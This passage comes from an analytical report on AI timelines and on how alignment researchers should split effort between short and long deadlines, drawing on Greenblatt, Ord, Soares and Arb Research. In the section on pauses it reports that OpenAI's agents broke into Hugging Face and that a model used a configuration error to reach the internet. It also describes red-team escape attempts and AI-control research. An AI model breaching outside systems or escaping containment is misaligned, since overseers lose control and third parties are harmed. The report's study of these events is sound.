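Forecasts can also move towards later dates. After seeing the 2025 models, Greenblatt roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). He may since have moved back towards earlier dates. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate would give him a reason to move his March forecast earlier.

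### From the milestone to the deadline

The deadline for alignment research differs from all of these dates because it also depends on how long people can still correct the AI systems after the milestone and how long it takes to put a research result into use.

deadline = milestone + time in which correction is still possible − time needed to adopt the result

Two people who expect full automation of AI research on the same date can still disagree by years about when theoretical alignment research must be finished to be useful. Suppose that date is the end of 2031. If people keep control of the automated researchers for three years and a new result takes one year to adopt, research finished by the end of 2033 can still help. If people lose control immediately and adoption takes two years, the deadline is the end of 2029, four years earlier.

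The time for correction can even be negative. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they're right, the decisive moment comes when a company puts that system to work, which may be well before any AI could take over the world. Research that would have aligned the later, more powerful systems comes too late if nobody can still apply it.

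However, people may keep their influence for years. Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and trust that senior jobs require, and could take anywhere from six months to twenty years to acquire them. Governments could also stop further training once they saw what the systems could do. The decision-importance shares in the DIAL calculation reflect this possibility.

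Adoption can take a long time too. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning, writing, waiting for a publisher and at least a year after publication. Somebody would have to turn a theorem about agency into a training method, show that the method works on large models and persuade companies to pay for it.

Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of full automation within five years, but the chance that the deadline falls within five years can be lower or higher. If correction stays possible for three years after automation and adoption takes one year, the deadline comes two years after automation. It then falls within five years only if automation comes within three, which has about a 30% chance, interpolating between his two figures. If adoption takes longer than the period of correction, the deadline comes before automation, so the chance that it falls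 within five years is above 50%.

### Pauses and a deliberate slowdown

The date also depends on what people decide to do. In 2026 AI companies began to interrupt their own work for safety reasons. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. For two weeks OpenAI stopped the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

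That second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, METR and the research group Redwood Research disclosed several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified the fixes.

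Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. No slowdown is visible yet. METR did its review at Anthropic during the weeks around Amodei's appeal and found progress at about double the old rate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised new safety and security steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Lifland and colleagues have since called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

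The pauses so far have lengthened timelines by weeks at most. They show that a company will stop when it finds a specific failure and resume once it believes it has fixed it. A longer halt would need a reason that software patches can't remove, and it would have to bind competitors.

If governments or companies did agree to slow AI research, the agreement could turn a short timeline into a medium or long one even without a technical obstacle. Suppose AI research is two years of full-speed work away from automation. At a quarter of full speed, that work would take eight years, which is a medium timeline. To reach a long timeline, developers would have to work at less than about 13% of full speed for 15 years, or stop altogether for 13. So moderate slowdowns mostly move probability from short timelines to medium ones, and only a strict agreement that lasts through several changes of government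 adds much to the probability of long ones. The agreement might also fail suddenly. Unless it also covered chips, they would keep accumulating during a halt in training, and developers could then finish the remaining research faster than they could have before the halt.

Forecasts that assume no slowdown can be adjusted for the chance of one. Suppose someone puts the chance of a short timeline at 75% if nobody intervenes and 10% if there is a major slowdown, and thinks a major slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance of a short timeline is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%. Each additional ten percentage points of probability on a major slowdown would lower that figure by 6.5 percentage points.

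### How much probability each range deserves

With timelines measured from late 2026, Greenblatt's March figures imply slightly more than a 50% chance of a short timeline, and the Metaculus date implies slightly less than 50%. Interpolating between the points in Ord's forecast gives roughly 25% short, 30% medium and 45% long. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put at least 60% on long timelines, since their figures imply about a 60% chance that general AI comes after 2050 or never. Lifland and colleagues put well over 50% on short timelines, assuming nobody slows development.

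One reasonable estimate for the automation of AI research is about 45% short, 25% medium and 30% long. The probability of short timelines is higher here than in Ord's forecast because he made his before METR's assessment and because most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. It is lower than in Lifland and colleagues' forecast because theirs excludes a slowdown and relies on redacted data from one company, and because AI working alone still fails at many short tasks. These numbers are judgments, so someone who trusts the Anthropic data could choose up to 65% short and as little as 15% long, while someone persuaded by the OpenAI and Google figures could choose 30% short and 45% long. Expecting people to keep control for several years after automation is also a reason to move some probability to later deadlines.

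Short and long timelines both matter under all three of these forecasts, even though the forecasts differ widely. With the invented leverages from the earlier table, the experimenter gets between 60% and 84% of the expected value of her safety tests from short timelines, depending on the forecast. The theorist gets between 46% and 77% of his work's expected value from long timelines. If he ignored them, he would undervalue his work by almost half even on the forecast that gives them only a 15% chance.

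## Neglectedness and predictability: the argument for targeting short timelines

In his comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt argues that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines. Besides thinking an early arrival likely, he gives four reasons why work has more leverage there:

- Fewer people will have worked on the problem.
- Researchers can aim their work more accurately, because less will have changed by the time people need it.
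- The risk is higher, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher.
- People think more concretely about things that are close, which he expects to protect them from some biases.

The third reason depends on whether people can reduce the extra risk, since a disaster nobody can prevent offers no leverage, however likely it is. The fourth is a guess about psychology, and he offers no evidence for it.

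tlevin condenses Greenblatt's case into neglectedness and tractability. On a longer timeline, many more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and work already under way will have time to pay off. On a shorter one, we probably already know which companies and countries will build powerful AI, roughly which techniques they will use, and which politicians will be in charge.

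### How much less work an early deadline gets

The size of the neglect advantage depends on how fast the field grows. The *Methodology* page of Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, puts growth at around 20% a year. If the field had 620 people in 2025, the count given earlier, and keeps growing at that rate, it will do about 3,300 researcher-years of work in the next 4 years and about 116,000 in the next 20. If it grew at the same rate in the past, it has already done about 3,100.

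By the deadline, the problem will have received about 6,400 researcher-years of work on the four-year timeline and 119,000 on the 20-year one, a ratio of about 18. (The median guess for a similar ratio among Cotton-Barratt's respondents was 10.) If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, so a researcher-year has about 18 times as much leverage on the shorter timeline, assuming all of this work is equally relevant.

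Most of that advantage comes from work that nobody has done yet. Twenty years of growth at 20% a year would make the field 38 times as large, with about 24,000 people. If the field stopped growing today, the ratio would be only 2.8. So anyone who relies on a large neglect advantage is also predicting that AI safety will become a big field if there is time.

The same growth is why people already in the field matter so much to the argument. If the present 620 all keep working, they will do about three quarters of the research over the next four years, but only about a tenth over the next 20. On a short timeline, they can't leave much of the work to their successors. Many of them are also young, and inexperienced researchers usually get less done in a year, so short timelines are more neglected than the number of researchers suggests.

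### Nearsightedness and the design of future AI

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have helped more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the problem better.

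Ord used this nearsightedness to argue for postponing specific research on distant risks. It also supports doing specific research now on near-term risks, because the systems involved will probably resemble today's.

Forethought's three scenarios show how quickly other useful facts become uncertain. If full automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, perhaps after a slump in AI development. By 2045, Forethought thinks China is as likely as the United States to lead. A researcher with a new safety technique would therefore know whom to persuade to use it in the first scenario, but would have to guess in the third.

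A well-known early argument about alignment shows how assumptions about AI design can go wrong. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if people built "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that could replicate human behaviour but was built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought that if it became superhuman, developers would most likely have trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high reward. Because of that assumption, his main worry was that developers could reward a system for something easy to calculate, such as a company's profit, but had no way to turn human wishes into a reward. A powerful system trained for profit might manipulate governments to get it.

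The assumption was only half right. Developers do use reinforcement learning, but first they train their models to predict enormous amounts of human text. Forethought argues that this gives models a deep understanding of human values, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values than it would be with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. Teaching a machine what people want is therefore a much smaller part of the problem than it seemed in 2016, but it is still difficult to make the machine reliably act on that understanding, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

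Christiano also made an early case for working on what researchers can foresee, and that part of his argument still holds up. He claimed only that prosaic AGI had a reasonable chance of happening, above 10%, but thought this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research, because researchers could already study the methods and any other kind of AGI would probably share many of them. He also thought known methods were much more likely to matter if powerful AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years (by 2031) as if it arrived later. He based that figure on diminishing returns, so his argument already combined neglectedness with predictability.

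He also pointed out that not knowing which AI design developers will choose can reduce the productivity of research only by a limited factor. Suppose the right research depends entirely on which of several designs they choose, and the most likely design has probability p. A researcher who bets on that design has a chance p of doing useful work, so learning the design in advance would make the research at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25%, the research would be at most four times as productive.

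Christiano's limit helps us judge Ord's suggestion that early research could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. If uncertainty about design were the only reason for this difference, even the best available guess about the design would need less than a 10% chance of being right. That seems too pessimistic for AI in 2030 but quite possible for AI in 2050, when developers may use a design that nobody has thought of yet. The limit doesn't cover Ord's other reasons, such as better tools and work that someone else would have done anyway.

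### The 500 researchers

A planner who takes both early and late arrival seriously, and wants to divide the field's effort evenly between them, may need to divide it unevenly now. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum shows why with a thought experiment. It assumes that 500 people are the only ones who will ever work on AI safety, and that AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 or exactly 20 years.

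If half of the 500 researchers work on each case in the first decade, the 10-year case gets 2,500 researcher-years. If AI doesn't arrive by then, all 500 switch to the 20-year case, which ends up with 7,500. Both cases get 5,000 only if everyone spends the first decade on the 10-year case.

Equal totals are a sensible aim here. They also give the best overall chance of success if the two cases are equally likely, returns are logarithmic, the two problems are equally hard, and work on one is useless for the other. If the cases aren't equally likely, each should get a share of the 10,000 researcher-years equal to its probability. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the 10-year case should get 2,500, and half the field should work on the 20-year case from the start. So the example supports concentrating entirely on the early case only if that case is at least as likely as the late one.

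The conclusion is stronger if the field grows. If the 500 researchers grow in number by 20% a year, they do about 13,000 researcher-years of work in the first decade and 80,000 in the second. Even if everyone spends the first decade on the 10-year case, the 20-year case gets six times as much work. By the same rule, everyone should start with the 10-year case as long as its probability is at least 14%. But if half of the original 500 leave after ten years, nobody replaces them, and the two cases are equally likely, 125 people should start on the 20-year case immediately.

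Work with a long lead time also changes the answer. Suppose success in the 20-year case requires a theory that takes 15 years to develop in sequential steps. Somebody has to start by the fifth year, because adding more people later can't make up for the lost time. If 25 of the 500 researchers started then, the 10-year case would lose 125 of its 5,000 researcher-years. On the logarithmic rule, with a problem that might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, this lowers the chance of success in the early case by about 0.3 percentage points. If the two cases are equally likely, the early start is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success in the late case by more than that.

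That bar is low, so even a planner who wants nearly everyone working on the early case should usually make an exception for slow work that the late case needs. The exception covers only the people required to keep that work moving, and they don't have to start today. A 15-year project with a 20-year deadline can wait five years while its researchers learn more about AI.

The example also treats researchers as interchangeable, but a mathematician who could do little for the early case gives up little by starting on the late one. Money can be saved, unlike a researcher's working hours, so a donor can hold half of a fund for the second decade.

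### Whether short timelines are still neglected

The most detailed recent figures are Arb Research's estimates of how many full-time equivalents worked on each research agenda in the year to November 2025. The table shows a selection.

| Agenda | Aim | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour through further training | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a model has learned | 100–200 |
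| Safeguards | Detect and block attacks and misuse while a model is running | Over 100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| AI control | Get useful work from a model that may be misaligned, without letting it do harm | 5–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process would work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network's behaviour mathematically, to predict rare failures | 1–10 |
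| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and whether they share them | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Work out how an AI could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI | 3 |

Arb Research's estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. Iterative alignment alone has nearly seven times the higher figure. The total excludes general work on agent foundations, for which the review has no estimate, and may count some people twice because they work on several agendas.

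The ranges are also coarse, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), Alex Altair estimated that his agent foundations group had averaged 2 people that year, against the review's range of 1 to 10. But the organisation-by-organisation count gives a similar picture, with agent foundations groups that are still active accounting for 8 of the 620, or just over 1%. That count probably misses many academics (a member of one university group put its technical staff at 18, not the 10 listed), but it would have to miss a great many theorists to change the comparison. The survey doesn't collate public funding figures, so it can't be used to check whether funding follows the same pattern.

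Short timelines can still be neglected even though most of these people work on current models. The premise concerns the total amount of work done before a deadline, while the table shows how researchers divide their time today. Suppose nine tenths of the 620-person field prepares for AI in four years, and everyone switches to the 20-year case if it hasn't arrived by then. With 20% annual growth, the four-year case gets only about 3,000 further researcher-years, while the 20-year case gets about 113,000.

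The current safety effort is also small compared with the industry. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers, and under 1% at one. OpenAI has since moved resources towards safety, which makes the short-timelines case somewhat less neglected, but the figures don't measure how much less.

Someone can accept the premise without concluding that even more people should move to short timelines. tlevin's DIAL figures put 44% of the weight before 2029, but tlevin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is especially far from what those figures imply. If the field already focuses on short timelines about as much as it should, a new researcher has no general reason to choose them over long ones.

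A method can also be neglected when the timeline as a whole isn't, and vice versa. If theory stays at 40 researchers, it will receive 800 researcher-years over the next two decades, less than iterative alignment gets every two years. Researchers on a long timeline would then have a huge amount of experimental work to draw on but very little theory.

Some methods suited to short timelines are almost as neglected as theory. AI control is meant for the first systems that could do serious harm, and at most 50 people were working on it. Iterative alignment, the largest category, has over 500 people, but they are mainly on teams that turn raw models into products, and companies would employ many of them even if nobody worried about catastrophe. According to Arb Research, the usual case for this work assumes that progress is fairly smooth and that models won't be deceptive from the start. If a short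 timeline is dangerous because those assumptions fail, much of this work won't help. A researcher persuaded by the neglect argument should therefore look at control before joining the largest teams.

### When there is too little time to act

The main objection to targeting short timelines is that very short ones leave no time to change anything. The forum post with the 500 researchers concedes much of this. If a company is a year away from transformative AI and expects its competitors to release dangerous models within weeks or months of that, only people in unusually strong positions can do much. International agreements and systems for auditing training runs take years to establish.

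Neglect makes each year of work more valuable on a short timeline, but there are fewer years in which to work. Using the totals calculated earlier, one year of work is an 18 times larger share of all the work on a four-year timeline than on a 20-year one. An experienced researcher who works until the deadline therefore contributes nearly four times as large a share on the four-year timeline. Someone who first needs three years of training has one useful year on the short timeline and 17 on the long one, and so contributes about the same share on both.

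The usual reply is that some people don't need to wait. Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money on a short timeline. It finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can do direct work immediately should focus on short timelines. OpenAI's 11-day pause is an example of how fast insiders can act, but its staff were fixing specific faults in software they already ran, and no outside researcher could have done the same in that time.

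The objection is a strong one against advising a first-year student to plan for AI in 2028, but it has little force when the advice is for a safety engineer at an AI company. For people between those two, its strength depends largely on how short the timeline is. A researcher who needs 18 months to finish a project can contribute little if the deadline is one year away, but a good deal if it is four years away.

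A more radical objection is that no amount of time would be enough, because nobody can align AI built with known methods. In 2016, when some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held roughly that view, Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this requires ruling out every possible approach, and that the existing arguments came nowhere near doing so. He added that strong evidence of impossibility would be extremely valuable. Developers would then know that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building the AI, so they would need to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

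### What the argument implies for theory

If all of Greenblatt's premises hold, a researcher who could do either kind of work should prefer work that people can use within a few years. The theorist in the earlier example, whose theory of agency will take twelve years, gains almost nothing from the neglect of short timelines, because his chance of finishing within four years is so small that multiplying it by 18 still leaves it close to zero.

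But the premises favour work that is timely and aimed at foreseeable systems, and some theoretical work meets both conditions. Researchers on heuristic explanations study the kind of neural network in use today. They want to predict properties of its outputs at least as accurately as running it on a sample of inputs would, which would help with failures too rare to appear in any sample. The UK's AI Security Institute works on asymptotic guarantees, which developers could use to support a formal argument that a system is safe. Between 10 and 50 people work on developmental interpretability, which uses mathematics to find when a model acquires new structure during training, so that developers could intervene before it acquires bad goals.

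Christiano's case for prosaic AGI was largely a case for research of this kind. None of the alignment proposals he knew of in 2016 was ready to try, and researchers needed good ideas before they would know what experiments to run for the ones he considered. A strong proof that a popular safety method can't work would also meet the premises if it came in time, because developers could drop the method without waiting for a complete theory to replace it.

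The case for this kind of theory is stronger because theoretical methods are neglected. Suppose 40 people have worked on a theoretical problem and 1,000 on an experimental one for the same length of time. Suppose also that the problems are equally important and researchers know equally little about how hard they are. Under the logarithmic rule, one more year of work is 25 times as likely to solve the theoretical problem as the experimental one. The next researcher should then choose theory even if a theoretical solution has only a 5% chance of reaching developers in time and an experimental one is certain to. This reasoning works only if the theory might yield something useful soon. The logarithmic rule assigns some chance of success to every extra year, which is wrong for a project that can't produce anything before its twelfth year.

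Agent foundations researchers address nearsightedness differently. They try to prove results that hold however the agents are built, so that they don't have to guess which design will win. One small group in Arb Research's survey starts from the possibility that later AI will run on a different kind of computing system, where present methods of inspecting and steering models would stop working. Such general results are very useful if AI arrives in 25 years and its design is still unknown. They are much less useful on a four-year timeline, because researchers can already study something close to the systems that will matter, and they would still have to turn a theorem about all possible agents into advice about those systems.

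## Serial depth: the argument that theory needs long timelines

A theory of agency that takes twelve years to develop can't help on a four-year timeline, however neglected it is. Its defenders answer that it could help a great deal on a longer one. That is a reason to work on it today only if adding researchers couldn't shorten the work to a few years and starting later would do some harm.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

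Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project explains serial depth using the example of a skyscraper. Builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next, so beyond some point a bigger crew doesn't finish sooner. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, that research may work the same way. People who start late then have to use more researchers over fewer years, and each researcher adds less.

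Ord was less certain of this than of any other factor in the essay. He thought it was obvious that nobody should save all the research labour for the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years ahead the work must begin. The examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most. He was also unsure how to weigh an early start against the risk of spending those years on the wrong problem.

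Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a much stronger claim in a note on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thinks that people can't do much of alignment research in parallel, and that the serial part is what holds the field back. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in parallel. The other 100 make up four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. With 184 people, the whole effort would therefore take 25 years, and hiring 10,000 wouldn't shorten it.

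Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who help to advance AI because they expect to learn more about alignment from more capable systems. If AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the long projects finish a year too late, even if everyone else has finished. He says his real view is more complicated, but he expects calendar time to be scarcer than researchers.

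### Which problems are supposed to be serial

Soares puts the theoretical understanding of minds at the serial end, along with any work that needs the right concepts before it can start. Observing how existing systems behave is at the parallel end, because thousands of people can do it at once. By that rule, most of agent foundations is serial. For example, a proof that an agent will keep its goals when it rewrites itself needs a definition of goals and an account of an agent that is part of the world it is changing. Nobody can make much progress on the proof until both exist.

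He draws his explanation from the history of science, where he thinks a technical field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts. The next generation learns enough from those concepts to see the problem clearly, and is young enough to try a different approach. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, quantum physics and other fields. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks 25 years would be fast, and five years would be too few however large the field became.

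One reason to doubt this argument is that engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. The usual answer is that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, and that large teams can divide up the work only once somebody has worked out how to do it in principle.

But extra people can help even before that stage, because they can search in parallel. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches to a theory, only one of them works, and it takes a team three years to find out whether a given approach does. One team trying them in random order needs about 16 years on average to find the right one, while ten teams each trying a different approach need only three, even though the work on each approach is still serial.

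Theorists also disagree about whether theory must be developed far before anyone tests it by experiment. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which helps researchers from other sciences move into AI safety and supports much speculative basic research. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that she had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because their authors had no experiments to guide their next steps. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, said he preferred getting quick feedback from current AI systems to working in the traditional order of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering.

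Adam Scholl objected that it was hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work that way. In the reply preserved under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Teixeira agreed that the evidence behind new fields often doesn't look like ordinary experiments. But he rejected the idea that theorists without a superintelligent system to study must first spend a long time on philosophy, and said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industry of their day.

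This exchange bears on how long the chain of steps would take. It could plausibly take 25 years if each step has to wait for a new generation of theorists, but the same number of steps might take five if experiments on current models can expose a bad concept within months. Nobody has measured the serial depth of an alignment theory, and the two available figures, Ord's couple of years and Soares's 25, differ by a factor of about twelve. If the lower figure is right, the case for targeting long timelines is also weaker, because theorists could finish even on a short one.

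### The case for planning on twenty or fifty years

If the chain is long, nobody can finish the theory on a short timeline, and theorists should plan for a late deadline. Soares reasons similarly about the whole field. He thinks AI will probably arrive too soon for decades of alignment research, but he expects more time in the futures that go well.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks AGI requires several more important ideas about intelligence, which depend on a few unusually original thinkers and come largely one after another. If so, serial depth delays AGI as well as alignment theory, which makes long timelines more likely. But if companies can build AGI by scaling up and refining existing methods, as most forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 believe, serial depth delays only the theory and is a reason to expect it to come too late. Progress since he wrote in 2023 has been faster than most forecasters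 expected, which counts somewhat against his view.

His argument about funding holds even if his forecast is wrong. Even if all funders shared an accurate view of when AGI will arrive, and each supported the few projects that seemed best given that view, their combined spending could still be badly divided because nobody had checked what the others were paying for. For example, ten funders who can each support three projects might agree on a ranking in which the top three produce results within ten years and the fourth takes thirty. Each of the top three then gets ten grants and the fourth gets none, even if the tenth grant does very little. Researchers stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders, seeing no good proposals, don't notice that such projects are missing.

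The serial depth argument is a strong reason to check whether slow work gets enough support, but it doesn't show that an extra theorist has the most leverage on the longest timelines. A theory may be very likely to succeed if AI arrives in 40 years, whether or not anyone works on it in 2027.

### Starting now or starting later

One objection is that later researchers can do the work. They will know what advanced AI looks like and will have better mathematics, so they will waste less effort. Defenders of theory reply that some steps have to start now or the last ones will come too late. Which side is right depends on how much slack there is. In the earlier example, a 15-year project with a 20-year deadline can start up to five years late and still finish on time, but any longer delay makes it miss the deadline.

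Suppose a project takes s years, and if nobody starts it now, somebody will start it d years from now. It finishes in year s if it starts now and in year s + d if it starts later. Starting now therefore changes whether it meets the deadline only if the deadline falls between s and s + d, because the project would miss an earlier deadline and meet a later one either way.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let s = 12 and d = 5, and compare two people who both see a 10% chance that the deadline falls in years 12 to 17.

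| | Expects an early deadline | Expects a late deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline before year 12 | 80% | 20% |
| Deadline in years 12 to 17 | 10% | 10% |
| Deadline after year 17 | 10% | 70% |
| Theory ready if work starts now | 20% | 80% |
| Theory ready if work starts in five years | 10% | 70% |
| Difference made by starting now | 10 points | 10 points |

The person who expects a late deadline is four times as confident that the theory will be ready, but both people have the same reason to start today, which is a 10% chance that doing so makes the difference. An even later deadline would add nothing to that chance, however likely it was.

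Real forecasts can give an even smaller number. Interpolating Ord's forecast, and treating his milestone as the deadline, gives about a 6% chance that the deadline falls between 12 and 17 years from late 2026. On the same figures, the theory has a 49% chance of being ready in time if work starts now and a 43% chance if it starts in five years, so nearly nine tenths of the chance would remain after a five-year delay.

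Even these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the theory works and that developers use it. If there is a 50% chance that a usable theory exists and a 20% chance that today's theorists are working on the right version of the problem, the 10% in the table falls to 1%. That may still justify a small team, because in the earlier example with 500 researchers, moving 25 of them to slow theory for five years lowered the figure for the early case by only about 0.3 percentage points.

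Better-informed future researchers may also work faster. If those who start five years from now need only nine years instead of twelve, they finish in year 14, and starting now helps only if the deadline falls between years 12 and 14. If they need seven years or less, starting now gains no time. AI that does part of the research could have the same effect.

On the other hand, perhaps nobody else would start in five years. The value of d depends on what other people will do, which can matter more than the AI forecast. If the subject would otherwise lie untouched for 30 years, starting now determines whether the work is finished in time for any deadline between years 12 and 42. On Ord's forecast, the chance of a deadline in that window is about 23%. The theorist in this report's running example had six times as much leverage if AI arrived in 25 years as if it arrived in four. For a twelve-year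 project, that advantage exists only if nobody else would take up his problem within the next 13 years.

### When nobody knows how long the theory will take

The calculation so far treats the twelve years as known. In practice, a theorist might know only that the work will take between 5 and 100 years. If we spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Cotton-Barratt does for difficulty, we get these chances that the theory is ready in time.

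| Deadline | Work starts now | Work starts in five years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 0% | 23 points |
| 15 years | 37% | 23% | 14 points |
| 30 years | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| 50 years | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

A head start is no longer worthless when the deadline is late, because the theory might take 28 years or 48. But it helps steadily less as the deadline gets later. Although the theory is most likely to succeed if the deadline is 50 years away, a five-year head start helps most if the deadline is ten years away. So if other people will take up the work in five years anyway, theorists should care most about the nearest deadlines they have any chance of meeting, which means medium timelines.

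If nobody else will ever do the work, the gain is the full figure in the "Work starts now" column, which rises from 23 points to 77 as the deadline moves later. In that case, the long-timelines argument is correct. But the argument also requires that the next generation won't do the work unless this one starts it, so someone can accept everything Soares says about serial depth and still reject the conclusion.

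### Successors and early results

Both calculations assume that the theory is worth nothing until it is complete and that researchers are interchangeable, so they leave out some of the best reasons to begin early.

If Soares is right that each generation has to learn the last one's flawed concepts before it can replace them, then training successors is one of the steps in the chain. People who start in five years, after the present theorists have left, would have to rebuild that knowledge from papers. If this takes them three years, the window in which starting now matters widens from years 12–17 to years 12–20. As in the growth model, theorists may contribute more by training students than by proving theorems.

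Kidd uses the term "connector" for a researcher who links exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes founds a new line of research. Developing one often takes years, and he thinks the ideal programme would last 12 to 24 months, compared with ten weeks at MATS (plus an optional four months). The AI safety job market also has little demand for connectors, so a funder who wants them in 2035 can't count on being able to hire them a year earlier.

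Unfinished theory can also change what other people work on. Ord's 2014 essay made an exception for such work. He thought people might need some specific research early to learn whether a risk was credible and which parts deserved attention, or to give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. An early proof that a popular safety method can't work could redirect dozens of researchers.

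MIRI's agent foundations team may be an example. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, a MIRI employee said that, in their personal opinion, many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how people in AI talk about agency. This is some evidence that early theory spreads, but it comes from a colleague, and influencing how people discuss agency falls far short of making an AI system safe.

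### Waiting for a moratorium

A moratorium on advanced AI would provide the extra years that slow theory needs, so theorists could wait for one. Kidd and a commenter named James argued about this under *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Kidd thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls, leaving time to design highly reliable agents. In the second, people build AI systems just good enough to help with alignment research, ban anything more powerful, and have those systems solve the rest of alignment, while existing theory helps people check the results.

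James replied that a moratorium would make it worthwhile to start projects that take a long time to produce results. But he thought people should wait until they knew they had the time, and not start while the decisive period still seemed likely to come soon. He found the idea of theorists checking AI's work more persuasive, though he hesitated to bet on that too.

Waiting for a moratorium before working on theory is attractive because, if the moratorium never comes, researchers will have spent the intervening years on something more likely to help. If it comes and lasts indefinitely, they will have lost nothing by waiting, since they will have time to build the whole theory from scratch.

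The problem arises if the moratorium is temporary. Suppose theorists need twelve years and governments announce a halt three years from now. A team that waits for the announcement needs the halt to last twelve years, while one that starts today will have done three years of work by then and needs only nine. The early start therefore matters if the halt lasts between nine and twelve years, assuming the deadline comes as soon as it ends. If a halt is 20% likely and would have a 25% chance of lasting between nine and twelve years, starting today has a 5% chance of making the difference. Someone who expects any halt to last two years, or fifty, should agree with James, because starting early would make no difference in either case.

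A reader of MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made the same point about research on uploading human minds to computers. The reader argued that people should start building the field before any pause, so that trained researchers are ready when the pause begins. The reader noted that this argument fails if the pause lasts indefinitely, but thought a limited or fragile pause was more likely.

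James's rule is also hard to apply, because a moratorium won't become certain on a particular day. An agreement could collapse after three years, or governments could renew it year by year for thirty. A theorist who waits to be sure of twelve more years may never start. The rule makes more sense for people who could switch to theory quickly, such as mathematicians now running experiments, than for a group whose members would scatter and lose the habit of working together.

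### How MIRI moved from theory to policy

MIRI was the main organization working on agent foundations for about a decade. Its leaders accept that theory needs a long time, but they stopped concentrating on this work.

According to MIRI's strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, but MIRI made no effort to expand it.

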